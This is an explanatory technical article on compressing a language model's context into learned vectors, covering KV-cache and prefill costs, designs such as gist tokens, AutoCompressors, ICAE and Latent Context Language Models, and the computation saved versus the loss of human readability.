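# Compressing a language model's context into learned vectors, and what this costs in human readability

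## How a language model uses context, and why long context is expensive

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It takes in a stretch of text, called its context, and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. A program picks one piece, adds it to the end and runs the network again, until the answer is complete. The network's parameters, billions of numbers that stay fixed once training ends, hold general knowledge from training. Anything specific to the task has to be in the context, including the question, the document it concerns, the earlier turns of a conversation and the output of programs the model has run.

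The amount of text that fits in a model's context has grown quickly. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces the growth from about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 128,000, then to 1 million and 10 million. Processing that much text is expensive, so engineers look for ways to shorten it first, which is called context compression. Some methods produce a shorter text in ordinary language. Others replace the text with a small number of vectors (lists of numbers) that a network has learned to produce and that people cannot read. Judging whether such vectors are worth using requires knowing why long text is expensive, and following a single sentence through a model helps explain this.

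### From a sentence to numbers

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary. The sentence "The crane flew over the construction crane.", from Vary's Oxford lecture *LLM Intro Course* (2026), becomes eight tokens, one for each of the seven words and one for the full stop. The tokenizer splits rarer strings into smaller pieces. In OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, "tiktoken is great!" becomes six tokens because "tiktoken" splits into "t", "ik" and "token". Models use different vocabularies, so the same text can be more tokens for one model than for another.

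The model then looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a row of numbers, the token's embedding. The size of the table depends on the model. Llama-3-70B, the 70-billion-parameter model that Singh (2026) uses as the running example in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, has a vocabulary of 128,256 entries and embeddings of 8,192 numbers each. In that model, the sentence is now eight lists of 8,192 numbers. Both occurrences of "crane" have the same list at this point, although one is presumably a bird and the other a machine.

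What separates them is attention, the operation by which the model moves information between positions. The network is a stack of layers, 80 in Llama-3-70B, and each layer rewrites the eight lists. Within a layer, the model multiplies the list at every position by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update the second "crane", it compares that position's query with the keys of all positions up to and including its own. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions:

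output = softmax(q · Kᵀ / √d) · V

Here q is the query, K and V are the stacked keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into weights. If the key at "construction" scores highly, the second "crane" receives much of the value stored there, and its list stops resembling that of the first. Each layer runs many such comparisons in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own query matrix. A small network then processes each position separately and passes the result to the next layer.

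A position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The first "crane" therefore receives nothing from "flew", and any evidence that it is a bird has to accumulate at later positions. Because positions don't depend on later text, adding text at the end leaves all earlier keys and values unchanged, so the model can compute them once and keep them.

### Prefill and generation

The stored keys and values are called the KV cache. In the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*, Xiao and Zhu (2026) divide inference into two phases according to what happens to the cache.

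In the first phase, called prefill, all eight tokens go through the layers together, and every layer saves a key and a value for each position. The model then converts the list at the last position into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, and the program picks a token. Suppose it picks "It".

Generation then proceeds one token at a time. The model looks up the embedding of "It" and sends that single position through all the layers. Each layer computes one new query, key and value, appends the key and value to the cache, and compares the query with the nine keys now stored. The model does not need to recompute anything for the first eight tokens. It then outputs a probability for each candidate tenth token, and the cycle repeats.

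Prefill produces no visible text. An article in ACM Queue explains that how long it takes determines the time to first token, which is the delay between sending an input and seeing the output begin. After that, the speed of generation determines how fast the words appear. Long context slows both phases, for different reasons.

### The size of the cache

Each token adds the same number of bytes to the cache:

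bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value, and the head dimension is the length of each vector. For Llama-3-70B at two bytes per number, the product is 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2, or 327,680 bytes. The crane sentence takes up 43 bytes as plain text and about 2.6 million bytes as cache.

The formula counts key-value heads because modern models often have fewer of them than query heads. Llama-3-70B has 64 query heads in each layer, but groups of eight share one set of keys and values. The older and much smaller Llama-2-13B has no such sharing, and its cache needs about two and a half times as many bytes per token. DeepSeek-V2 stores a single compressed vector per layer instead of separate keys and values, which reduces the cache to 69,120 bytes per token. As Singh points out, these designs change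 the amount of memory needed per token, but doubling the context still doubles the cache.

### The two parts of prefill

Prefill takes roughly this many arithmetic operations:

operations ≈ 2 × P × s + 2 × L × H × d × s × (s + 1)

where P is the number of parameters, s the number of tokens, L the number of layers, H the number of query heads and d the head dimension.

The first part is proportional to the length of the text. In a model where every token passes through every parameter, each parameter contributes one multiplication and one addition per token, so P parameters and s tokens require 2 × P × s operations.

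The other part comes from attention and grows with the square of the length. The first token has one key to compare with, the second has two, and so on up to the eighth, which has eight, so the crane sentence needs 36 comparisons in each head of each layer. A text of sixteen tokens needs 136, nearly four times as many. Each comparison takes 2 × d operations, and mixing in the value takes another 2 × d. Adding these up over all positions, heads and layers gives the term in the formula.

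The term that grows with the square of the input length adds little computation when the input is short, and accounts for most of it only when the input is very long. Singh calculates from formulas, without timing a real machine, that this term makes up 55 percent of the total computation for Llama-3-70B at 128,000 tokens. Shortening the context therefore reduces computation at least proportionally, and by somewhat more when the text is long.

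### Why long context also slows the output

One might expect the cost of a long document to end once prefill is over. It does not, because every new token brings a new query, and in standard attention that query has to meet every stored key and then draw on every stored value. The processor must fetch the entire cache from memory for each token that it produces. It must also fetch all the parameters:

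bytes read per generated token = parameters × bytes per parameter + tokens in context × cache bytes per token

Generation is slow mainly because the processor has to fetch data from memory. When a model serves a single request, the processor does only about one arithmetic operation for each byte it fetches. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI processor, could do about 295 in the time it takes to read that byte, so its arithmetic units are idle most of the time. Xiao and Zhu describe generation as limited by memory and prefill as limited by computation.

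The cache is the only data the processor reads at each step that grows with the context. For one user with a modest document, the growth is small. *Where Activation Sparsity and KV-Cache Sparsity Cross in LLM Decoding* (2026) reports that one layer of the small model Llama-3.1-8B needs 436 MB of parameters at every step, and that the cache adds 2 MB after 512 tokens and 134 MB after about 32,000.

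Long contexts are a bigger problem for busy servers, which process many requests in one batch. The server reads the parameters once for the whole batch, but it has to read a separate cache for each request. For Llama-3-70B, Singh puts the point at which cache reading overtakes parameter reading at 427,000 tokens for a single request, but at only 13,400 tokens per request for a batch of 32. The caches also compete for memory. Zweiger, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* that a single request can occupy many gigabytes, and memory taken up by one long context is unavailable for several shorter ones.

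Engineers can reduce some of this time and memory use without shortening the context. If many requests begin with the same document, the server can keep that document's cache and skip the repeated prefill. This shortens the wait for the first token, but the model still reads every cache entry as it generates. Storing each number in fewer bits makes the entries smaller. Some newer architectures read only selected parts of the cache, or replace most of their attention layers with layers that need no growing cache. Gou (2026) notes in the survey *From Long Context to Selective Memory* that such designs usually require further training, and that outsiders cannot apply them to a model they can use only through a company's interface.

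Gou also gives a reason to shorten context that would hold even if memory were cheaper. Long inputs mix relevant evidence with repetition and outdated material, and models use information less reliably at some positions than at others. They are especially likely to miss evidence in the middle of a long input.

### Four ways to shorten context

The methods that do shorten context fall into four families:

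- Deleting words: a program scores the words or sentences of a text, drops those that seem redundant or irrelevant, and passes on the rest.
- Writing a summary: a language model writes a shorter account of the text, which takes the place of the original.
- Evicting cache entries: the system discards the stored keys and values of positions that seem unlikely to matter later.
- Replacing text with learned context vectors: a trained network turns the text into a few vectors, and the model receives these where it would have received the embeddings of the tokens.

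These methods differ in how much memory and time they save. Eviction makes the cache smaller, but *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (Li, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) points out that many eviction methods need a prefill of the full text before they can choose what to discard. With those methods, the user waits about as long as before for the first token. A summary leaves the model less text to process afterwards, but a model has to write it token by token, which is slow. The network that produces learned context vectors processes its input in parallel, much as prefill does, and it can be far smaller than the model it serves.

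A language model can accept vectors that stand for no token. The layers of Llama-3-70B operate on lists of 8,192 numbers, and these lists don't have to come from the embedding table, which holds 128,256 fixed ones. A learned context vector can be any list of the same length, so it can carry the content of several tokens at once if one network has been trained to produce such lists and another to use them. Because the vector doesn't have to match any entry in the table, a person can't look it up there and read off a word.

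Papers call these vectors gist tokens, memory slots, summary vectors, soft tokens or latent tokens, among other names. The network that makes them is the compressor, and the model that receives them is the answering model. The compression ratio is the number of original tokens divided by the number of positions that replace them, so a compressor that turns 1,600 tokens into 100 vectors has a ratio of 16.

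Systems in everyday use mostly still work with text. Zweiger and colleagues report that they rely heavily on summarising older context or dropping it. Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex replace the earlier part of a long session with something shorter so that the session can continue, a step known as compaction. Zweiger and colleagues consider summaries poorly suited to this because they can lose so much information that later work suffers. Gou considers learned representations harder to inspect than compressed text. An engineer can read the text to see what remains, but with vectors it is hard to tell which facts have survived, or where one was lost when the answer is wrong.

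A person can read a coding agent's text summary to see what the agent has kept from the first hours of its work, but learned context vectors would show them only a table of numbers. Whether this loss of readability is justified depends on how much computation the vectors save, how much detail they preserve, whether anyone can turn them back into language, and whether a readable text could have done the job as well.

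## How a long text becomes a few learned vectors

Feldman and Artzi (2025), in *Simple Context Compression*, give a formal definition of what a compressor should do. For a text T of L tokens and a compression ratio r, the compressor returns C = L / r vectors (rounded up), each as long as one of the answering model's token embeddings. A perfect compressor would leave the answering model's predictions as they were, whatever prompt P follows the text:

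p(next token | T, P) ≈ p(next token | z₁, …, z_C, P)

Here z₁ to z_C are the learned context vectors. The condition constrains only predictions, so two compressors could satisfy it with quite different vectors for the same text.

A compressor computes its vectors from a whole passage, so the same few words can lead to different vectors in different documents. A token embedding, by contrast, depends only on which token it stands for, which is why both occurrences of "crane" started out with the same list of numbers. Chevalier, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Language Models to Compress Contexts*, suggest that a compressor's vector can represent something more abstract than any single token.

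Engineers also use vectors that don't correspond to words to adapt a model to a task. They place a few trainable vectors before the input, keep the model's parameters fixed, and adjust the vectors until the model does the task well. The resulting vectors, called a soft prompt, serve only that task. In 2022, Wingate and colleagues used the same procedure to train a soft prompt that made a model respond as it would with a given text in its context. Chevalier and colleagues point out that this training has to be repeated for every new text. A compressor has learned from many texts how to produce such vectors, so a new text only has to be run through the network.

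An evicted cache is different again, because each key and value left in it still belongs to one token of the original text.

### What the compressor learns from

The compressor turns a text into vectors, and the answering model makes predictions from them. Nobody knows in advance what the right vectors for a text are, so the training program uses the quality of these predictions to improve the compressor. It calculates a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. It then works backwards through both networks to find how each of the compressor's parameters contributed to the loss, and changes those parameters slightly to reduce it. This works even if the answering model's own parameters stay fixed.

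The objective closest to the definition compares predictions with and without the full text. A copy of the model receives the text T, the prompt P and the answer so far, and outputs probabilities q for the next token. The answering model receives the same input with the vectors z in place of the text, and outputs probabilities p. The loss adds up the difference over all m tokens of the answer:

loss = Σᵢ KL( q(· | T, P, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁) ‖ p(· | z, P, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁) )

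KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σᵥ q(v) · log( q(v) / p(v) )

where v runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the text is the crane sentence, the question is what the first crane is, and only two answers are possible. With the full text, the model gives "bird" a probability of 0.8 and "machine" 0.2. If it gives each of them 0.5 when it has only the vectors, the divergence is 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4, or about 0.19. It would be zero if the probabilities matched exactly. Feldman and Artzi train with this objective alone.

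Its drawback is that the copy given the full text must be able to process all of it. Chevalier and colleagues wanted to compress documents longer than their original model could take in, so they didn't use this method.

Reconstruction needs no such copy. The answering model receives the vectors and has to reproduce the original tokens t₁ to t_L:

loss = − Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | z, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

At each step of training, the model receives the correct earlier tokens, whatever it would have predicted itself. Continuation uses the same formula with a different target. The model has to predict the tokens o₁, o₂ and so on that came after the compressed passage in the original document:

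loss = − Σⱼ log p(oⱼ | z, o₁ … oⱼ₋₁)

Any document can be used for both, because it already contains the correct output. Many designs add a final round of training in which the model learns to answer questions about the compressed text.

Experiments suggest that training on reconstruction alone does not produce vectors a model can use for other tasks, even though vectors that allow a model to reproduce a text must contain everything in it. In *ARC-Encoder*, Pilchen, Grave and Perez (2025) got nearly perfect reconstruction of passages of up to about 128 tokens at a ratio of 16, but the answering model could make little use of the vectors for anything else. It tended to repeat the whole passage instead of picking out the relevant part. When Li and colleagues trained on reconstruction alone in early experiments, the resulting model could only reconstruct, even when they left the answering model's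 parameters unchanged. When they trained on continuation alone, the model could work with the compressed context but often lost exact strings. Both groups therefore mix the two objectives. Since they used different models and compressors, the problem with reconstruction probably lies in the objective itself.

### The first designs

The research that led to current compressors began by compressing short instructions. Mu, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, noted that a service such as ChatGPT may process the same instruction millions of times a day. Their method fine-tunes a model on instructions in the ordinary way, but changes which positions can attend to which.

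To compress the instruction "Translate this to French", a program inserts one or more copies of a new token, the gist token, between the instruction and the input, "The cat". The gist positions can attend to the instruction as usual, but the program blocks attention from everything after the gist tokens to everything before them. The model therefore has to produce "Le chat" from the input and the gist positions alone. It can only do this reliably if the keys and values at the gist positions contain the instruction, and training changes the parameters until they do. Afterwards, a server can process an instruction once, keep the keys and values at the gist positions, and discard the rest. The change takes about ten lines of code, and training takes no more compute than ordinary instruction fine-tuning.

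The gist token's embedding is always the same, but the keys and values computed at its position in every layer vary with the instruction. In a model with the dimensions of Llama-3-70B, one gist token's keys and values contain 163,840 numbers, twenty times as many as an embedding.

Mu and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter model that used a single gist token with the same kind of model trained to use the full instruction. For instructions written by people, ChatGPT as judge preferred the gist model's output 45.8 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean equal quality. They also tried a readable alternative that keeps one keyword from each instruction, such as "salary" for a request to write a letter asking one's boss for a raise. This scored 24.6 percent, barely above the 22.2 percent for a model given no instruction. But one word is very little text, so this is weak evidence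 about how a proper summary would do. The instructions were also short, averaging about 26 tokens in the set written by people. The survey *Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2024) identifies training only on short prompts as the method's main limit.

AutoCompressors, which Chevalier and colleagues introduced a few weeks later, extended the idea to long documents. An AutoCompressor reads a document in segments of, for instance, 2,048 tokens, each followed by 50 special summary tokens. The last layer's outputs at the 50 summary positions become the segment's summary vectors, which go in front of the next segment as if they were token embeddings. With 2,048-token segments, the compression ratio is about 40.

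An older design, the Recurrent Memory Transformer, passed on only the summary of the most recent segment, so that a fact from the beginning had to survive being rewritten at every step. AutoCompressors keep all earlier summaries and place them side by side. The fourth segment of a document therefore comes after 150 vectors, 50 from each of the three before it. The training loss is continuation, summed over the whole document:

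loss = − (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ log p(xᵢₜ | earlier tokens of segment i, summary vectors of segments 1 to i − 1)

where xᵢₜ is token t of segment i and N is the total number of tokens. In tests on documents of about 30,000 tokens, the older design gained nothing when the compressed context grew from 14,000 to 28,000 tokens, while AutoCompressors still improved slightly.

The vectors improved a model's predictions less than the full text did. Chevalier and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among at each token, so lower is better. A version of Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.40 without earlier context and 5.07 with 6,144 earlier tokens compressed into 150 vectors. A model that received those tokens as text reached 4.76, and it reached 5.06 with only 512 tokens of text.

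AutoCompressors and gist models both change the parameters of the model that produces the output. *In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model* (Ge, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system, ICAE, that leaves this model unchanged. ICAE answers with the original Llama and compresses with a copy adapted by LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices, about 1 percent of the model's size, and keeps the original parameters fixed. The compressor processes up to 512 tokens of text followed by 128 memory tokens. The answering model receives the compressor's outputs at those 128 positions, called memory slots, in place of the text's token embeddings, which shortens a 512-token text by a factor of 4.

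ICAE was also an early example of combining the objectives. Ge and colleagues first trained the compressor to reconstruct and continue text from a large general collection, then trained it on 240,000 examples that each contain a context, a prompt and a response. A compressor trained in both phases could match one that skipped the first phase while using half as many memory slots.

An embedding can hold less information than the keys and values a model computes for a token across all its layers. *500xCompressor* (Li, Su and Collier, 2024) keeps ICAE's LoRA compressor and unchanged answering model but, like gist models, passes on the compressed tokens' keys and values from every layer instead of embeddings. This doesn't enlarge the answering model's cache, because an embedding also takes up a position there once the model has processed it.

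Li, Su and Collier compressed up to 480 tokens into 16, 4 or 1, a ratio of up to 480. With the compressed text, the model kept 62 to 73 percent of its full-text performance. They tested on paper abstracts published after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have answered from memory. At answering questions, the method was about as good as ICAE when 16 tokens stood for 500, but clearly better with a single token. The extra width of keys and values seems to matter most when there are very few positions. But keys and values take up so much space that Feldman and Artzi consider them impractical for storing compressed documents for later use.

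### Latent Context Language Models

These early systems worked with short passages or lost much of the text's content, and most were trained on at most a few billion tokens. Latent Context Language Models, which Li and colleagues presented in 2026, apply similar ideas on a much larger scale. The compressor has an encoder with 0.6 billion parameters, a pooling step that merges neighbouring vectors, and a small network called an adapter. The answering model has 4 billion parameters. Both the encoder and the answering model started as openly available Qwen3 models.

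The encoder processes text in windows of 1,024 tokens. At a compression ratio of 16, a text that fills exactly one window becomes 64 vectors as follows:

1. The encoder passes all 1,024 tokens through its layers together and outputs one vector for each, h₁ to h₁₀₂₄. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier ones, so h₁₆ reflects the first 16 tokens and h₁₀₂₄ can reflect the whole window.
2. The pooling step divides these vectors into 64 consecutive blocks of 16 and averages each block. The first result is z₁ = (h₁ + … + h₁₆) / 16, and the last is z₆₄ = (h₁₀₀₉ + … + h₁₀₂₄) / 16.
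3. The encoder and the answering model use vectors of different lengths, so the adapter converts each average separately: sₖ = W₂ · GELU(W₁ · norm(zₖ) + b₁) + b₂. The matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vectors b₁ and b₂ are learned parameters, norm rescales its input, and GELU is a fixed curve that lets the adapter do more than a single matrix could.
4. The answering model receives s₁ to s₆₄ where it would have received 1,024 token embeddings. The question follows as ordinary tokens, and prefill and generation proceed as usual.

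The encoder is trained together with the step that averages sixteen vectors into one, so it can learn to arrange information in a way that survives the averaging.

A longer text takes several windows. A text of 4,000 tokens fills three and leaves 928 tokens for a fourth, so the encoder produces 64 + 64 + 64 + 58 = 250 vectors. It processes each window separately, so if a name occurs in one window and a pronoun that refers to it in the next, the answering model has to connect them. Separate processing also lets the encoder work on many windows at once. Li and colleagues run 32 at a time, whereas an AutoCompressor must finish one segment before it starts the next.

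Training all three networks together from the start worked poorly. At the beginning, the answering model has never received anything like the adapter's output, and the large corrections that follow can damage abilities it already has. Li and colleagues therefore release the parameters in stages:

| Stage | What changes | Training material | Tokens at ratio 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Adapter | General mixture | 38.8 billion |
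| 1 | Adapter and encoder | General mixture | 77.7 billion |
| 2 | Adapter, encoder and, more slowly, answering model | General mixture | 182.5 billion |
| 3 | Everything | Instructions and responses | 97.5 billion |

The encoder takes in about 195 billion tokens and the answering model processes about 201 billion positions, for a total of nearly 400 billion.

The general mixture contains web text, code, mathematics and long documents. A program divides each document into alternating compressed and plain stretches, from one pair for a short document to as many as eight pairs for a very long one. The loss counts only predictions in the plain stretches. This is the continuation objective, though usually the first half of a document is compressed and the second half is the target. With alternating stretches, the answering model learns to use vectors anywhere in its context. Reconstruction makes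 up about 17 percent of the mixture.

Stage 3 uses about 21 million examples, including conversations, questions about long documents, and records of models using tools. For many of the reasoning problems, the program leaves the question as text and compresses parts of the worked solution, so the model also learns to continue from compressed versions of its own earlier steps.

Changing the answering model could make it worse at handling ordinary text, a risk that ICAE avoided. Li and colleagues tested for this by running the retrained models with compression switched off. On RULER, a set of synthetic tests of how well models find and combine information in long inputs, the retrained models scored at most 4.4 percentage points below the original. On the more natural tasks of LongBench, they scored slightly above it. In early experiments, keeping the answering model fixed or training it only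 through LoRA gave substantially worse results, so for this system at least, the retraining seems worth a small loss on ordinary text.

### What the architecture search found

Published compressors differ in so many ways that comparing them doesn't show which design choices matter. Li and colleagues therefore trained a series of small models from scratch, varying the design choices under matched conditions. The encoder and the answering model had 0.6 billion parameters each, and every training run used 38 billion tokens and a compression ratio of 16.

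With a window of 16 tokens, the encoder processes each block in isolation. Widening the window to 256 lowered the loss considerably, and widening it to 1,024 lowered it further, but by less. Letting neighbouring windows overlap required extra computation and didn't consistently help. Averaging did at least as well as special tokens like those in AutoCompressors and ICAE. It also did about as well as joining the sixteen vectors end to end, which discards nothing before the adapter. In the full-size models, joining was slightly better at a compression ratio of 4 and averaging was slightly better at 16.

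A simple adapter that converts each vector separately worked better than one with an attention layer in the small models, but the two performed similarly in the large ones. The encoder worked better when it started from a model trained to represent the meaning of texts than when it started from an ordinary language model, although the gap narrowed with more training.

The search ranks designs by their loss, which imperfectly predicts their performance on real tasks. When Li and colleagues replaced the 4-billion-parameter answering model with an 8-billion-parameter one, the loss fell clearly, but the RULER score at 4,000 tokens dropped from 75 to 71. They suspect that their training material suited the smaller model better. For the choice of window and attention pattern, though, tests of full-size models on real tasks matched the search's results.

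### Where other recent designs agree and differ

Comparing two compressors from 2025 shows which of these choices they share despite having different goals. Pilchen and colleagues built ARC-Encoder for answering models that must stay unchanged, while Feldman and Artzi wanted the simplest design that would work.

| | ARC-Encoder | Feldman and Artzi | Latent Context Language Models |
|---|---|---|---|
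| Encoder starts from | Llama 3.2 3B without its last two layers | A copy of the answering model | A 0.6B text-embedding model |
| Each encoder position draws on | The whole text | The whole text | Earlier text in its window |
| Merging | Averages queries in the last attention layer | Averages output vectors | Averages output vectors |
| Answering model | Fixed | Trained through LoRA | Fully trained |
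| Main objective | Reconstruction and continuation | KL divergence | Continuation, some reconstruction |
| Main compression ratios | 4 and 8 | 4 to 128 | 4, 8 and 16 |

All three merge neighbouring positions, so the number of vectors grows with the length of the text. ICAE uses 128 memory slots however short the passage is, and Pilchen and colleagues point out that a fixed number of slots can even make a very short text longer. Feldman and Artzi also found that averaging gave better answers than special tokens across several model families. Most of that gap closed when they let the special tokens attend to each other in both directions, which the older design did not allow.

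ARC-Encoder merges tokens in the encoder's last attention layer. It averages the queries of neighbouring tokens, for example four at a time, and leaves all keys and values unchanged. Each averaged query then goes through attention as usual and collects values from the entire text. Plain averaging would weight the four tokens equally, but here the attention weights determine what the merged vector contains, which can include information from far outside the group.

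The designs differ most clearly in whether the encoder can draw on later text. Feldman and Artzi start from a language model and remove the restriction to earlier positions, so that every vector can include information from the whole document. In Li and colleagues' direct comparison, however, encoders restricted to earlier text consistently reached a lower loss, even though an encoder has the complete text and nothing to predict. This could be expected of their full-size encoder, which had always worked with the restriction, but small models with random starting parameters also did better with it. The small-model result is the stronger evidence, though it comes from a single project.

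Whether to train the answering model depends partly on what the compressor is for. Because ARC-Encoder leaves the answering model fixed, one encoder can serve several. Pilchen and colleagues trained a shared encoder for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B by picking one of the two at random at each training step. Each model needs its own adapter and special tokens, which together have less than 1 percent as many parameters as the encoder. A company could in principle add such a compressor to a model already in service without changing how that model handles ordinary text. Li and colleagues got poor results with fixed answering models, which suggests that quality could suffer, but their project differs too much from ARC-Encoder for a direct comparison. ARC-Encoder's first training phase used 2.6 billion tokens, and its main tests involved contexts of 30 to 1,500 tokens.

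Feldman and Artzi also avoid the need for a different compressor for each ratio. They run the encoder over a text once, then average its output in blocks of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. The answering model uses each version separately, and training adds up the six losses before updating any parameters. The resulting compressor can produce vectors at any of these ratios and performs only slightly worse than compressors trained for a single ratio.

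### A separate cache for each body of text

Training a compressor takes a lot of compute, but afterwards each new text needs only a pass through it. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a small KV cache, called a cartridge, for one particular body of text, such as a company's annual report or a patient's records. Because this method has no compressor, a cartridge is closer to Wingate's soft prompts than to learned context vectors in the sense used here.

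The procedure starts with a cache of, for example, 2,048 positions, filled with the keys and values of the first 2,048 tokens of the text. Training then changes only these keys and values, while the model's parameters stay fixed. On LongHealth, a test with questions about medical records, accuracy was 55 percent when the cache started this way and 30 percent when it started as random numbers.

At first, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained the cache to predict the text itself. It memorised the text almost perfectly in a 107th of the memory, but the model then answered other kinds of questions badly, much like the compressors that had trained only on reconstruction. Their solution is to have the model write its own training material. A program puts a chunk of 512 to 4,096 tokens into the context, along with a general request such as to ask a question about it or to summarise it. The model writes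 a question and then an answer. Training then uses the KL objective to bring the predictions that the model makes with the cartridge close to those it makes with the chunk:

loss = Σᵢ KL( p(· | chunk, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ‖ p(· | cartridge, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of the generated question and answer. The chunks also get around the limit on how much text the model can process at once. One cartridge covers a textbook of 484,000 tokens, for a model that can take in 128,000.

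Averaged over their tests, cartridges matched the quality of having the full text in context with 38.6 times less memory. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a cartridge of that quality takes about 30 minutes to train on eight H100 processors. That can be worthwhile if thousands of people ask questions about the same documents, especially if the training runs overnight on idle machines. A coding agent that has to compact its session while the user waits can't spend half an hour on training, and its context will have changed by the next time it has to compact.

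## How much computation learned vectors save

A compressor has to process the whole text before the answering model can start, so it reduces total computation only if it uses less than it saves the answering model. Latent Context Language Models are a good test case because their starting models are public and Li and colleagues timed the finished system. The answering model is a further-trained version of Qwen3-4B. In the example below, it receives a text of 65,536 tokens, about as long as a short novel, first in full and then at a compression ratio of 16.

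### A text of 65,536 tokens

Qwen, the Alibaba group that develops the model, lists 4.0 billion parameters and 36 layers, each with 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads. The head dimension is 128. At two bytes per number, each token adds 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes to the cache, and the whole text adds 9.66 GB. After compression, the model receives 4,096 vectors. Each uses as much cache as a token, so the cache shrinks to 0.60 GB.

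For the computation, the prefill formula applies to both networks. The encoder started as a model for which Qwen lists 0.6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and it has 16 query heads of dimension 128. It processes the text in 64 separate windows of 1,024 tokens:

encoder operations ≈ 2 × 0.6 billion × 65,536 + 64 × (2 × 28 × 16 × 128 × 1,024 × 1,025) ≈ 78.6 trillion + 7.7 trillion

| | Full text | Compressed 16 times |
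|---|---|---|
| Positions in the answering model | 65,536 | 4,096 |
| Cache | 9.66 GB | 0.60 GB |
| Encoder | none | 86 trillion operations |
| Answering model, parameter term | 524 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Answering model, attention term | 1,267 trillion | 5 trillion |
| Total computation | 1,791 trillion | 124 trillion |

Compression therefore reduces the computation about 14-fold. The true reduction is probably somewhat larger, because the parameter counts include embedding tables, where a model only looks up rows.

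The encoder accounts for 70 percent of the remaining computation. Making the text 16 times shorter divides the answering model's parameter term by 16 and its attention term by 256, but the encoder still has to process all 65,536 tokens. Because it has 15 percent as many parameters as the answering model, this takes 15 percent of the computation in the original parameter term, while the answering model's own parameter term falls to about 6 percent of the original. A higher compression ratio would not help much, because the encoder's 86 trillion operations would limit the saving to about 21-fold even if the answering model had nothing left to process.

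The saving also depends on the encoder's short attention windows. If every position in the encoder could attend to all earlier text, attention in the encoder alone would take 493 trillion operations, and the total saving would drop to about threefold. An encoder as large as the answering model would reduce the saving to much the same level, even with short windows. *FlexComp* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder this large as usual in compressors such as ICAE and 500xCompressor.

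Compression saves a smaller share of the computation on shorter texts, because attention accounts for less of it. For 4,096 tokens, the same formulas give about a fivefold saving with the small encoder. With an encoder as large as the answering model, compressing and then answering would take 36 trillion operations, against 38 trillion for processing the text directly, so compression would save hardly any prefill computation the first time the text is used.

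For a single request, compression reduces the data read per generated token from 17.7 GB to 8.6 GB, including 8 GB of parameters in both cases, so generation could be about twice as fast. The reduction is larger when a server processes many requests together. An Nvidia H200 processor has 141 GB of memory, enough for the parameters and 13 full caches of this size, ignoring working memory. With 13 requests in a batch, compression reduces the data read at each step from 134 GB to 16 GB. The same processor could hold more than 200 compressed caches.

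### Measured speed and memory

Li and colleagues measured the time to first token, including the encoder's time, on a single H200 GPU serving one request at a time. They ran the answering models in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. At 64,000 tokens, the system with a ratio of 16 took 0.21 seconds.

Another way to get faster answers is to give the full text to a smaller model. At this length, Qwen3-0.6B took 0.97 seconds with the full text and Llama 3.2 1B took 0.81 seconds, both slower than the much larger compressed system. They were also far less accurate on LongHealth5, a version of the medical-records test that puts five documents into the context. Qwen3-0.6B answered 32.75 percent of the questions correctly and Llama 3.2 1B answered 22.50 percent, compared with 66.25 percent for the compressed system.

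Qwen3-0.6B has only 0.6 billion parameters, but it is slower than the compressed system, which contains an encoder of the same size and an answering model with 4 billion parameters, because Qwen3-0.6B attends across the whole text. By the formulas above, it needs 571 trillion operations for 65,536 tokens, 4.6 times as many as the compressed system, and the measured times differ by the same factor. Some of this agreement must be luck, since the formulas don't account for how efficiently the processor handles each kind of work. But they are about as accurate at a compression ratio of 4, where they predict one-sixth as much computation as the uncompressed 4-billion-parameter model needs, and Li and colleagues measured a wait one-sixth as long.

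At that ratio, compression lowered the answering model's LongBench score from 47.1 to 45.6. This was still slightly higher than the 45.3 that the original model scored with the full text, but the answering model had received further training. At ratio 16, the compressed system scored about ten percentage points lower on LongHealth5 than the original model with the full text, which answered 76.75 percent of the questions correctly.

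At ratio 16, peak memory grew slowly with the length of the text, from 9 GB for 4,000 tokens to 23 GB for 512,000 and 37 GB for a million. The parameters of both networks take up about 9 GB of this. The formula gives 4.8 GB for the compressed cache at 512,000 tokens, so working memory must account for much of the rest. At a million tokens, peak memory was 65 GB at ratio 8 and 121 GB at ratio 4.

Li and colleagues measured these times with the reuse of stored caches between requests switched off. If the server already holds a document's full cache, learned vectors lose most of their advantage in time to first token but keep their advantage in memory and generation speed.

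Zhao and colleagues measured generation speed on a busier system, which handled 96 requests at once, each with a context of 8,192 tokens. They used a model with about a billion parameters and a compressor called SAC. Raising the compression ratio from 15 to 510 shrank the combined cache from 1,638 MB to 51 MB, but only about doubled the number of tokens generated per second, from 3,920 to 7,791. Once the cache is small, reading the parameters and other fixed work take up most of the time, so further compression saves little time. The higher ratio also made the answers much worse. On question-answering tests similar to the training data, the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 100, fell from 53.8 to 39.6.

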